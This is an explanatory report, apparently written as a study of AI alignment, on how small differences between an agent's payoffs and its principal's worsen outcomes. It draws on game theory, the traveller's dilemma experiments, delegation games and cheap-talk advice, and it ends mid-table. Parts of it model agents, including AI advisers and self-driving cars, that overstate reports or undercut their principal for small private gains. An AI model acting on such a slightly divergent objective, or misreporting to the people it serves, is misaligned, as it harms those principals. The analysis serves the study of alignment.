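# How outcomes worsen when an agent's payoffs differ slightly from its principal's

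## Identical payoffs as a benchmark, and what a slight difference can mean

In economics and game theory, a principal is a party whose interests are at stake in some task, and an agent acts or gives advice on the principal's behalf. For example, a patient relies on a doctor, a shareholder on a manager, and a passenger on a self-driving car. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the case in which everyone wants the same thing, and they have studied differing goals for almost as long. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use the same models, because a machine built to serve someone may pursue an objective that is close but not identical to that person's.

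A large conflict of interest can be expected to do damage, but the effect of a small one is harder to judge. An agent whose goals nearly match the principal's might deliver close to the best possible result or something far worse, depending largely on what counts as a near match and how the two parties deal with each other.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. An action can be a whole plan that covers what the player will do in every situation that might come up. Players prefer outcomes with higher payoffs, and where chance plays a part, they want the highest average payoff. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, uses "payoff" and "utility" interchangeably, as does most of the literature.

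A player's best response is a plan that gives them the highest payoff available when the other players' plans are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, in which each plan is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two internet users who each choose between software that slows down when the network is congested and defective software that does not. Each waits 1 millisecond if both use the correct version and 3 if both use the defective one. If only one uses the defective version, that user waits 0 and the other waits 4. The defective version is faster for each user whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both use it and wait 3 milliseconds.

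### When everyone has the same payoff

That trap disappears when the players share a payoff function. Such a game is a common-payoff game, or team problem. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. The team-optimal outcome is the best they could reach by coordinating fully, and the plan that produces it is always an equilibrium. The proof takes three lines:

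1. Choose a joint plan that gives the highest common payoff.
2. If one player departs from it, the new joint plan cannot pay more, because the old one already paid the maximum.
3. The player who departed receives that same common payoff, and so gains nothing.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this "obvious point" to a 1972 book by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. The point still holds when plans are randomised. As *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* points out, a randomised plan's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the plans it mixes, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

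A common-payoff game can also have suboptimal equilibria. Emmons and colleagues imagine two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The common payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both serve the same group. Suppose each taxi chooses a group by tossing a fair coin. They split up half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5, and neither taxi can improve on this alone, since the other's coin toss keeps the chance of splitting up at one half. The coin tosses are therefore an equilibrium that falls short of the optimum, even though the taxis have no conflict of interest. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) gives a further condition on the players' costs under which every equilibrium of a team problem is optimal.

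The loss is the team-optimal value of the principal's payoff minus what the principal actually gets, and it is the measure of failure from here on. The coin-tossing taxis have a loss of 0.5. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) averages the same quantity over several principals and calls it "welfare regret".

The three-line proof depends on its last line, where the departing player's gain equals the team's gain. If the agent's payoff function differs slightly from the principal's, the two gains may no longer be equal. Some departures may then benefit the agent and harm the principal, and the proof does not show how large that harm could be. This matters in practice because some formal models of human–machine cooperation assume that payoffs are identical. In an assistance game, as Emmons and colleagues describe it, the robot's payoff is exactly the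 human's, even if the robot still has to learn what that payoff is.

### A running example

One small model will serve for most of what follows. Chance draws a state s between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent sees s and the principal does not. Someone then chooses an action a, also a number. The payoffs are

- principal: −(a − s)²
- agent: −(a − s − b)²

The principal wants the action to equal the state, s, and the agent wants it higher by b, the bias. For example, s might be the budget a project needs, on a scale from nothing to the maximum, and the agent a project manager who always wants a little more. If s is 0.40 and b is 0.04, the principal's ideal budget is 0.40 and the manager's is 0.44. A budget of 0.42 leaves both equally and very slightly dissatisfied, with a payoff of −0.0004 each.

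At the team-optimal outcome, the action always equals the state and the principal's payoff is 0, so the loss is the average squared error. For comparison, a principal acting without help would choose 0.5 and have an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The agent might choose the action outright, choose within limits set by the principal, or only advise, sending a message after which the principal chooses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the advice version, calling the agent the sender and the principal the receiver. The messages are cheap talk, which means that sending one doesn't directly affect either party's payoff, nobody can verify it, and it binds no one. Researchers still use the model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the agent, with exactly these payoffs, at biases of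 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

The example is popular partly because it is convenient. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, says that most work on cheap talk uses the uniform distribution and squared errors mainly because the general case is technically difficult. The example also assumes that the bias is the same in every state, that both parties know its size, that upward and downward errors are equally harmful, and that the agent sees the state perfectly. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time leads to quite different kinds of small conflict.

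### Putting payoffs on one scale

The numerical difference between two payoff functions is not enough to show how close they are, because different numbers can represent the same preferences. Multiplying all the payoffs in a function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves every preference unchanged, including preferences between gambles. Shoham and Leyton-Brown trace this to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern on which modern utility theory rests.

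Raw differences in payoffs can overstate or understate how much a principal and an agent disagree. Suppose the principal values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, and the agent values them at 10, 30 and 50. The agent's payoffs are 20 times the principal's plus 10, so their preferences are identical. Now suppose there are two outcomes, which the principal values at 0 and 0.001 and the agent at 0.001 and 0. The payoffs for each outcome differ by only 0.001, but the preferences are exactly opposed.

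Standardising both functions before comparing them fixes this. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value, such as the average payoff, and divide by a measure of spread. In the three-outcome case, both parties' numbers become roughly −0.71, 0 and 0.71, so the apparent disagreement disappears. Their alignment score is 1 minus half the distance between the standardised functions, which gives 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. The loss also needs to be scaled because it is in the principal's units, and a loss of 5 could be large or small depending on the gap between the principal's best and worst outcomes.

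When an agent acts over many steps and collects a reward at each, its payoffs can differ from its principal's in more ways without changing the ranking of courses of action. *STARC* (2023) proves that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ by a combination of three changes. The first is positive scaling. The second moves reward among the possible results of a step while keeping the expected reward the same. The third, "potential shaping", assigns a number to each situation and adds to each reward the discounted change in that number over the step. Over a whole run these additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting point, which no choice can affect. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also treats rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent, so the distance between them is zero.

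In games with several players, one can go further and ignore payoff levels. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) measures the distance between two games by how much they differ in what players gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. This is useful for predicting behaviour, because a bonus that depends only on the other players' strategies doesn't change a player's best responses, however large it is.

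### Six kinds of slight difference

Even on a common scale, "slightly different" has at least six meanings, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

In the running example, the difference is a small shift in the ideal action. With b at 0.04, the manager's favourite budget is always 0.04 above the principal's. Dilmé separates the size of a bias from its shape, meaning how it varies with the state. For example, a central banker might agree with the public about low inflation but be a little stricter about high inflation.

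Two payoff functions are uniformly close if they differ by at most some small amount at every outcome. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) makes this kind of comparison, holding the players and actions fixed and varying only the payoffs. Suppose a passenger values three routes at 1.00, 0.99 and 0, and a self-driving car's objective scores them at 0.99, 1.00 and 0. The payoffs never differ by more than 0.01, yet the car prefers a different route, which may run through another part of town. So uniformly close payoffs can have ideal actions that are far apart. In the running example, a small shift b does imply uniform closeness, because the payoffs differ by at most 2b + b² as long as the action stays between 0 and 1. When b is 0.04, that bound is about 0.08.

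A small average gap between payoffs is a weaker condition than a small gap on every outcome. Suppose the agent and the principal agree fully on 999 of a thousand outcomes, but on the last the agent sees a payoff of 1 where the principal sees 0. The average gap is only 0.001, but the largest gap is 1, the full width of the scale. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a well-known measure of average closeness, which removes shaping and then computes a distance from the correlation between two reward functions over a chosen "coverage" distribution of situations and actions. The result depends heavily on which distribution is chosen. Sourbut and colleagues give every outcome some weight, including those that self-interested play would not produce, arguing that how a game ends does not change how far the parties' preferences disagree. Even when a measure gives weight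 to every outcome, an agent that searches hard enough may still find the one bad outcome in a thousand.

Some principals and agents agree on the ideal action in every state and differ only in how much they mind each kind of mistake. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) gives the example of two managers in one firm who both want to maximise profit, but one minds overproduction more and the other underproduction. In the simplest version, if the action is below the state, each party's loss equals the size of the miss. If the action is above the state, the principal's loss is still the size of the miss, but the agent's is half that. When both know the state, they agree on what to do. When they know only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the principal would choose 0.5 and the agent two thirds, so the disagreement comes entirely from uncertainty. The disagreement can be arbitrarily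 small. If the agent's loss from an action above the state were 95% of the principal's, the agent would choose about 0.51.

A conflict can also be serious but rare. *Toxic Types and Infectious Communication Breakdown* (Eliaz and Frug, 2020) considers an employer who hires people and matches each to a task. Once someone is hired, employer and worker agree on which task fits best. But every candidate wants a job, and the employer would rather not hire those of very low ability, called "toxic" types. If ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the employer's cut-off is 0.01, interests coincide for 99 candidates in 100 and are directly opposed for the remaining one. This resembles average closeness, except that chance decides whether a candidate is toxic, whereas the agent in the example with a thousand outcomes may be able to steer towards the bad one.

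Finally, the bias may be small without its exact value being common knowledge (something both parties know, know the other knows, and so on). Suppose b is either 0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The principal then knows that the agent's payoffs are close to its own, but not in which direction to correct the advice. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare a rule that forces such an adviser to reveal the bias with one that does not.

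### What has to be settled

For each of these six, let d be the size of the difference: the bias, the largest gap, the average gap, the discrepancy in the cost of errors, the probability of a clash, or the spread of possible biases. The basic question is whether the loss goes to zero as d does. If it does not, making the agent's goals closer to the principal's in that sense will never by itself bring the outcome close to the best one.

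If the loss does vanish, how fast it shrinks with the difference d matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on bringing an agent's goals into line. A first-order loss shrinks in proportion to d, and a second-order loss in proportion to d squared. Cutting the difference to a tenth therefore cuts a first-order loss to a tenth and a second-order loss to a hundredth.

The answers may also depend on which equilibrium the parties end up in. The taxis could fail with no conflict at all, and advice games have a similar problem because they always have a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the principal ignores them. Dilmé (2022) concentrates on efficient equilibria, those that no other equilibrium improves on for both parties, partly because they show how much distortion is unavoidable in strategic communication, whereas Sourbut and colleagues measure how much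 better the agents do than in the worst equilibrium. A small loss in the best equilibrium is possible with good coordination, but the principal can count on a small loss only if it occurs in every equilibrium.

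## Direct action under a slightly different objective

The easiest case to settle is an agent that acts alone. The principal delegates a decision to the agent, the agent chooses the option it likes best, and nobody else reacts. If the two payoff functions are uniformly close, the principal loses little, and the proof is about as short as the one for common payoffs.

Let u(x) be the principal's payoff from option x and g(x) the agent's, both on the same scale, and suppose they differ by at most e for every option. Let p be the option that maximizes u and q the option that maximizes g.

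1. u(q) is at least g(q) − e, because the two payoffs are within e of each other at q.
2. g(q) is at least g(p), because the agent likes q best.
3. g(p) is at least u(p) − e, because the two payoffs are within e of each other at p.

Together these give u(q) ≥ u(p) − 2e, so the loss is at most 2e. The self-driving car scored two good routes at 0.99 and 1.00, while its passenger valued them at 1.00 and 0.99. Here e was 0.01, and the car's choice left the passenger 0.01 worse off, half the maximum loss. The loss reaches 2e only if the agent underrates the principal's favourite by e and overrates its own choice by e.

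The proof holds for any number of options of any kind, including whole plans and gambles. It covers gambles because if two payoffs differ by at most e in every outcome, their averages also differ by at most e. The agent need not be a perfect optimiser. If it chooses an option worth k less to it than its best option, step 2 weakens by k and the loss is at most 2e + k. The proof does require the agent's and principal's payoffs to be within e of each other at every option the agent could choose, which closeness on average does not guarantee.

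### From no loss to the full bound

The loss can be much smaller than 2e, or even zero. Suppose the passenger values the routes at 1.00, 0.90 and 0, and e is still 0.01. The car's score for the best route is at least 0.99, and its score for the next one is at most 0.91, so the car takes the best route. In general, if the principal's favourite leads every other option by more than 2e, the agent chooses it too.

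A clear leader of this sort cannot exist when the options form a continuum, like the settings of a dial, because there are always other settings almost as good as the best. Suppose the agent maximises u + d·v, where v is some extra concern and d is a small number. At the principal's best setting the slope of u is zero and its second derivative, u'', is negative. Moving a short distance t away costs the principal about |u''|t²/2, while the agent's extra term grows by about d·v'·t, where v' is the slope of v. The cost grows with the square of the distance and the benefit only in proportion to it, so the agent moves a little and then stops, at about t = d·v'/|u''|. Putting that distance back into the cost gives

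loss ≈ d²v'² / (2|u''|).

With d = 0.01, v' = 1 and u'' = −2, the agent moves the dial by 0.005 and the principal loses 0.000025. If the dial runs from −1 to 1 and v is the setting, the payoffs differ by as much as 0.01 at the ends, so the general bound is 0.02, which is 800 times the actual loss. The loss is second-order in d. It is likewise second-order in b in the running example when the agent chooses the action outright, since the agent chooses s + b and the principal loses b².

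The argument depends on the shape of the peak. If the principal's payoff is −x⁴, which is very flat near its maximum, the same agent moves much further, to about 0.136, and the loss is about 0.00034. This loss shrinks in proportion to d^(4/3), more slowly than a second-order loss. If the payoff is −|x|, which has a sharp peak, an agent with d below 1 doesn't move.

The third possibility is that the principal's objective has two peaks of nearly equal height. Suppose a company can build a warehouse in either of two towns, and the principal values the best site in one at 1.000 and the best site in the other at 0.995. An agent that overrates the second town by 0.01 will build there. The towns may be hundreds of miles apart, but the loss is only 0.005, so judging the agent by how far its choice lies from the principal's would be very misleading here.

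The loss can be first-order only in near ties, so the average loss depends on how often near ties occur. Suppose the agent makes many such decisions, and the first town's lead is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If the agent underrates the first town by 0.01 and overrates the second by 0.01, it errs only when the first leads by less than 0.02. This happens once in a hundred decisions, with an average loss of 0.01 each time, so the average loss per decision is 0.0001, or e². The average loss therefore shrinks with the square of e, even though the largest loss from a single decision shrinks only in proportion to e.

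### When other players respond

Now suppose the principal's payoff u depends on several players, and each player i acts on a payoff function gᵢ that differs from u by at most e at every outcome. With identical payoffs, the team-optimal plan was an equilibrium because no player could gain by leaving it. With slightly different payoffs, a single player who leaves the plan can gain at most 2e, because the move cannot raise u, but the player's own payoff might be e below u before the move and e above it afterwards.

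Game theorists call a set of plans an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own plan. The team-optimal plan is thus a 2e-equilibrium. Players will keep to it if they ignore gains of that size, perhaps because working them out takes effort. Players who pursue every gain will leave it, and the outcome then depends on which plans they switch to.

The same arithmetic shows that any exact equilibrium of the game with slightly different payoffs is a 2e-equilibrium of the common-payoff game. If these equilibria converge as e shrinks to zero, and payoffs vary continuously with the players' plans, then the limit is an equilibrium of the common-payoff game, because the most any player could gain by deviating also shrinks to zero. Under these conditions, very small differences in payoffs cannot lead to outcomes far from every equilibrium of the common-payoff game.

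This does not guarantee a good outcome, because a common-payoff game can have bad equilibria as well as good ones, as in the example of the coin-tossing taxis, and the limit might be one of the bad ones. The good equilibrium can also vanish as soon as e is above zero, leaving a bad one as the only equilibrium for self-interested players.

### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the best-known example in 1994. *The Traveler's Dilemma*, his article in Scientific American, describes two travellers, Lucy and Pete, who bought identical antiques on a remote island and whose airline then damaged both. The airline's manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveller to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, whoever wrote the lower number receives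 that amount plus $2, and the other receives that same lower amount minus $2. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, Lucy gets $48 and Pete gets $44.

Without the $2 adjustment, this would be a common-payoff game in which both travellers receive the lower claim. If we treat that lower claim as the principal's payoff, the travellers are two agents who each have a small private interest in claiming less than the other. If the bonus and penalty are both R, each agent's payoff is always within R of the principal's, so R corresponds to e. The team-optimal outcome is for both to claim the maximum.

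Suppose first that the agents can claim any amount between a minimum and a maximum, including fractions of a cent. Three cases cover every pair of claims.

- If both make the same claim and it is above the minimum, either can shave off an amount smaller than R and gain, because the bonus more than makes up for it.
- If the claims differ, the agent with the higher claim receives the lower claim minus R, and would do better by matching it.
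- If both claim the minimum, neither can go lower, and going higher costs R.

So for any R above zero, in the only pure equilibrium (one without randomising), both agents claim the minimum. If claims run from 80 to 200, the loss is 120 whether R is 5 or a millionth. At R = 0, every pair of matching claims is an equilibrium, including 200 and 200. A tiny bonus removes all of these except the worst. This is consistent with the result about limits, because the minimum claims are also an equilibrium of the common-payoff game.

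The 2e bound does not prevent this because it limits the principal's loss from each step but not the number of steps. When one agent undercuts, the principal loses less than R, but the other agent then has a reason to undercut in turn, and this can repeat any number of times. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* calls this sequence of undercuts the "stairway to hell". A lone agent takes one small step away from the principal's best option and stops.

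The result depends on the size of the steps. If claims must be in whole dollars and R is 50 cents, an agent who undercuts a shared claim of $200 gets at most $199.50, so the top claim remains an equilibrium, as does every other matching claim. As in the clear-leader case, the team-optimal plan remains an equilibrium if every departure by a single player lowers the team's payoff by more than 2e. Basu's original rules have steps of $1 and a bonus of $2, so undercutting drives the claims down to $2 each, $98 less than each traveller could have had.

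Randomising doesn't help the players. With whole-dollar claims from $80 to $200 and a $5 bonus, no belief about the other player makes $200 a best response. A player who knows this, and knows that the other is rational, can rule out claims above $199, and then no belief justifies $199 either. Repeating the argument eliminates every claim above $80, but it needs a highest claim to start from. *A note on the equilibria of the unbounded traveler's dilemma* (Ispano, 2015) shows that without an upper limit the game also has a continuum of equilibria in which players randomise, and all of these equilibria pay more than the minimum.

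### What people do in the traveller's dilemma

Basu expected real players to ignore this logic, and many did when Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt tested the game at the University of Virginia in 1999. Holt describes the design in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*. Students made claims between 80 and 200 cents for ten rounds, with a new random partner each time, and the experimenters varied the bonus between 5 and 80 cents. In theory, the size of the bonus should not have affected claims, since the equilibrium claim was always 80 cents.

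With a bonus of 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 in the first round and approached 80 in the last four. With a bonus of 50 cents, they started somewhat higher and declined similarly. With bonuses of 20 and 25 cents, they stayed mostly between 100 and 150. With bonuses of 5 and 10 cents, they began at about 180 and rose slightly, away from the equilibrium. So in the laboratory the outcome stayed close to the best one when the payoffs were nearly identical and was much worse when they differed more.

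A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a player thinks the other's claim is equally likely to fall anywhere from 80 to 200. Raising one's own claim by a cent gains a cent if the other has claimed more. But if the extra cent carries the claim past the other player's, a bonus of R becomes a penalty of R, a loss of 2R. The two effects balance at a claim of 200 − 2R, which is 190 with a 5-cent bonus and 100 with a 50-cent bonus. With an 80-cent bonus, the best claim is the minimum of 80. Uncertainty about the other player therefore makes a high claim sensible when the bonus is small, even though both players would claim 80 if they could predict each other exactly.

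Capra and colleagues used a more careful version of this idea, the logit equilibrium. Players choose better-paying claims more often but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little money, and each player's beliefs match how the other behaves. An error parameter sets how noisy the choices are, and the experimenters estimated it at 8.3 from the students' choices. Holt works through the model on a spreadsheet with claims in steps of 10 cents, an error parameter of 10 and a bonus of 10 cents. If a player believes the other will claim 80, the average response is about 133. The response to that pattern of claims averages 166, and after two more rounds the average settles at 178, close to what the students did. With a bonus of 50 cents, the average converges to 80.

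This explanation implies that the students did well partly because they were imprecise, and that more exact optimisers with the same payoffs would do worse. When the error parameter falls to 1, the spreadsheet's claims end up at 80 even with the 10-cent bonus.

Evidence from more sophisticated players only partly supports this. Scientific American reports that Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play Basu's original version. Of the 45 who chose a single number, three chose the equilibrium claim of 2, ten chose 100 and 23 chose a number from 95 to 99. These players could follow the argument for 2, but they correctly expected their colleagues to claim high. The player who won the prize averaged $85 a game. Ariel Rubinstein found a similar pattern in a web survey of about 2,500 people, with claims from 180 to 300 and a bonus of 5. About 55 percent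 chose 300 and fewer than one in seven chose 180, though nobody was playing for money.

*Individual and Group Behaviours in the Traveller's Dilemma* (Morone and Morone, 2012) compared individual students with pairs who had to agree on a claim. Claims could range from 40 to 200. Individuals' median claims in the first round were between about 99 and 125, whatever the bonus. The median then rose by almost 4 a round with a bonus of 2 and fell by about 5 a round with a bonus of 40. Pairs started much lower, with medians of 58 to 65, perhaps because discussion had brought out the case for undercutting. Under the smallest bonus, the pairs' median later climbed towards the maximum, but 40 percent of the pairs kept claiming close to the minimum. The experimenters ran each treatment only once, with 20 decision-makers, so the difference between individuals and pairs should be treated with some caution.

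The bonus may affect claims even when the game isn't repeated. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites games that people played only once, with a minimum claim of 180 and a maximum of 300. With the smaller bonus, about 80 percent of players claimed between 290 and 300, and with the larger one, about 80 percent claimed 180. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied the two players' bonuses separately and found that a player's own bonus accounts for the whole effect of raising both together. In this report's terms, a player claims less mainly because of the gap between their own payoff and the common one.

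### Games near a potential game

The traveller's dilemma shows that small differences can be ruinous, but there are also general results that limit the harm. Ozan Candogan, Asuman Ozdaglar and Pablo Parrilo prove several in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*. A potential game has a single function for all players, the potential, which changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A common-payoff game is the simplest example, with the common payoff as its potential. *Decentralized Fictitious Play in Near-Potential Games with Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2021) notes that every plan that maximises the potential is an equilibrium, which extends the three-line proof for teams to this wider class.

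In a near-potential game, a player's gain from switching actions always differs by at most a small δ from the gain for the same switch in some potential game. If all the players' payoffs are within e of a common payoff, δ is at most 2e. Finding the nearest potential game to any finite game is a convex optimisation problem, which existing methods solve reliably.

Suppose players take turns, in random order, to switch to a strategy that raises their own payoff. Candogan and colleagues prove that, after some finite time, the players reach only combinations of strategies where none of them can gain more than δh by switching again, where h is the number of possible combinations.

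1. Eventually the players either stop at an equilibrium or keep returning to the same combinations.
2. If they go round a loop, the gains along it would add up to exactly zero in the nearby potential game, because the potential ends where it began.
3. In the actual game each gain can differ from its counterpart by at most δ, and a loop has at most h steps, so the gains add up to at most δh.
4. Every step on the loop is a gain, so no single one can exceed that total.

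The results are more informative about the quality of the outcome when players experiment a little. Under "logit response", each player usually picks the best reply but occasionally tries something else. As experimenting becomes rarer, play concentrates on combinations whose potential is within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum, where h is the number of combinations. When the nearby potential game has common payoffs, this bounds the principal's loss. The two taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they don't. They have four combinations, so with a δ of 0.01 the bound is 0.12. Serving the same group falls 1 short of the maximum, far more than the bound allows, so in the long run the taxis almost always split up. The small difference in payoffs is harmless here, and the players' own adjustments also get them out of the coin-tossing trap.

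These bounds are weak because of the factor h. In Basu's original game each traveller has 99 possible claims, which makes 9,801 combinations, so h is 9,801. δ is 4 relative to the game in which both travellers simply receive the lower claim, so δh is 39,204. That is useless as a limit on what a player could gain, since nobody in the game can receive more than $101. The same series of small steps makes the bound this large, because many small discrepancies can add up across them.

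Games with no potential game nearby lack even this protection. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose A, B or C, and both earn 1 if they match. If they don't match, one earns 1 and the other 0, as in rock, paper, scissors. Matching is an equilibrium because neither player can earn more than 1 by switching. But if the payoffs for matching are even slightly lower, then whatever the two choose, at least one of them can do better by switching to earn a full 1. Matching is then no longer an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium left, both players choose at random and earn about two thirds each on average.

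### Several principals, each with an agent

So far all the agents have served one goal, but in practice each may serve a different person. Sourbut and colleagues call this a delegation game, in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. They divide its possible failures into four kinds. An agent may want something different from its principal, or it may be bad at getting what it wants. The agents may also want different things from one another, or fail to coordinate on an outcome that would suit them all.

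Their main theorem limits welfare regret, the principals' average loss:

regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) + r[(W₀ − W_ε) + (1 − C)(W* − W₀)] + T

The first term reflects how well agents match their principals. There are n principals, Aᵢ is the alignment score of principal i's agent, and mᵢ measures the spread of principal i's payoffs. K converts the distance used in the alignment score into a maximum gap at any single outcome.

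The terms in square brackets concern the agents' average payoff. W* is the best they could reach, W₀ is what they get in their worst equilibrium, and W_ε is what they get in the worst approximate equilibrium that agents of their competence might play. C measures how well they cooperate, from 0 if they do no better than the worst case to 1 if they do as well as their individual competence allows. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' units. The remainder, T, arises because the conversion rate may differ between pairs of agent and principal. For example, a compromise can look fair to two agents who care equally about the outcome, even though one of their principals cares ten times as much as the other. T can be zero when the rates are all equal, or when all the agents have the same preferences.

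With one principal and one fully competent agent, only the first term remains, and it is the 2e bound in another form. An alignment score of A implies that the payoffs differ by at most 2Km(1 − A) at any outcome, and doubling that gives the theorem's 4Km(1 − A). The bound is weak when K is large. If the score uses a root-mean-square distance over N equally weighted outcomes, K is the square root of N. A score of 0.999 then limits the loss to at most 0.04 standard deviations of the principal's payoff when there are 100 outcomes, but to at most 4 standard deviations when there are a million, which rules out very little.

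The bracketed terms remain even when every agent scores perfectly, and they can be large. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game the two internet users faced when choosing their software. Suppose two agents each earn 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both betray, while a lone betrayer earns 1 and the victim 0. If each agent has exactly its own principal's payoffs and plays flawlessly, both betray, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. An agent gains only 0.01 by betraying a cooperator, and this gain can be made arbitrarily small while each principal's loss approaches 1, the full range of the payoffs. The forum post *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* builds the same kind of game and compares it to one in which your companion goes to a hideous jail if and only if you defect.

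The two principals in that example have a serious conflict, since a betrayal that gives one of them 1 leaves the other with 0. Another lemma in the paper shows that outcomes can be just as bad without such a conflict. It uses a traveller's dilemma in which the number of possible claims grows and the bonus shrinks relative to the range, so that the two principals' preferences become almost identical. The game always has only one equilibrium, and its regret approaches the full width of the scale even though each agent still matches its own principal perfectly.

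Small errors by the agents can do similar damage. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives every player their ideal payoff, but in which players who fall slightly short of their best responses may end up with almost their worst. This also matters when an agent's payoffs differ slightly from its principal's, because an agent with a slightly wrong objective can behave just like one that makes slight mistakes. The danger is smaller in games where every approximate equilibrium lies close to a true one, because the harm from small mistakes is then at most proportional to the distance between them.

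Simulations gave less alarming results. Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, held three of their four measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than competence, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Their theoretical bounds were looser in games with up to a thousand outcomes. However, these random games are a mild test, and ten outcomes are too few for a long series of undercuts.

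## Advice from an agent with a small constant bias

A small bias can do more harm when the agent only gives advice than when it sets the action itself, even though advice leaves the final choice to the principal. In the running example, the loss is b² if the agent sets the action and about b/3 if it only advises, even in the best equilibrium. With a bias of 0.01, those losses are 0.0001 and 0.0033.

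MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that if the parties have the same payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the agent reveals everything, and that if their payoffs are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives both parties the same payoffs as babbling. Crawford and Sobel built their model to find out what happens between these extremes.

### Why the agent can't simply tell the truth

The project manager from the earlier example sees the budget s that a project needs and wants s + 0.04. If the principal believes the manager's report and grants that amount, the manager will overstate the need by b = 0.04. For a project that needs 0.40, an honest report brings in 0.40, but a report of 0.44 brings in what the manager wants.

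The principal could subtract 0.04 from every report, but then the manager would do best to add 0.08. If the principal subtracts 0.08, the manager adds 0.12, and so on. Whatever the size of the correction, at least one of them could do better by acting differently.

Changing the language doesn't help either. If the messages revealed the state exactly, in any code, the principal would decode each one and set the action equal to the state. A manager whose project needs 0.40 could then get 0.44 by sending the message that normally means 0.44. So full revelation is not an equilibrium for any b above 0.

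This argument needs a continuum of states. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives an example with only three possible states, 0, 1/2 and 1, in which the agent can reveal everything in equilibrium if the bias is below 1/4. The smallest lie would move the action by 1/2, which overshoots the agent's ideal by more than the truth falls short of it. In general, if the states come in steps of size g, honesty is an equilibrium as long as the bias is at most g/2. A manager with a bias of 0.04 would have no reason to lie if budgets came in steps of 0.1. Whole-dollar claims protected the two travellers from a 50-cent bonus in the same way.

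### From numbers to intervals

With a continuum of states, the agent can still convey some information, but only coarsely. Let x < y be two actions that the principal takes in some equilibrium.

1. The agent prefers whichever action is closer to s + b, so it is indifferent between them in the state t where t + b is halfway between x and y.
2. In states below t the agent prefers x to y, and in states above t it prefers y to x. So every state that leads to x is at or below t, and every state that leads to y is at or above t.
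3. The principal's best action after a message is the average of the states in which the agent sends it. So x is at most t, and y is at least t.
4. Since t is b below the halfway point and x is no higher than t, the distance from x to the halfway point is at least b. The distance from x to y is therefore at least 2b.

Equilibrium actions must therefore be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Step 2 also implies that the states leading to any one action form a single interval. Even if the manager says "0.37", a principal who understands the equilibrium learns only which interval contains the state. Economists call these partition equilibria. Sobel and Crawford proved that all equilibria have this form under much more general assumptions than those of the running example.

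Vagueness makes the advice credible because it rules out small lies. A manager who wants slightly more can only claim the next interval up, which would bring in far too much.

### How long the intervals are

When all states are equally likely, the principal responds to an interval by choosing its midpoint. Suppose two neighbouring intervals, the lower of length L and the upper of length U, meet at t. An agent whose state is t must be indifferent between the messages for the two intervals, since otherwise agents just to one side of t would switch messages.

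The lower message leads to the action t − L/2 and the upper one to t + U/2, while the agent's ideal is t + b. The lower action is therefore L/2 + b away from the ideal, and the upper one is U/2 − b away. Setting these equal gives

U = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, because the agent prefers higher actions than the principal does. To offset that bias, the upper action has to be further from the boundary between the intervals than the lower one.

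If there are N intervals and the first has length l, the lengths are l, l + 4b, l + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1:

N·l + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so l = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

The first interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For the manager's bias of b = 0.04, this expression is 0.96 with four intervals and 1.6 with five, so there can be at most four.

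| Budget needed | Length of interval | Budget granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
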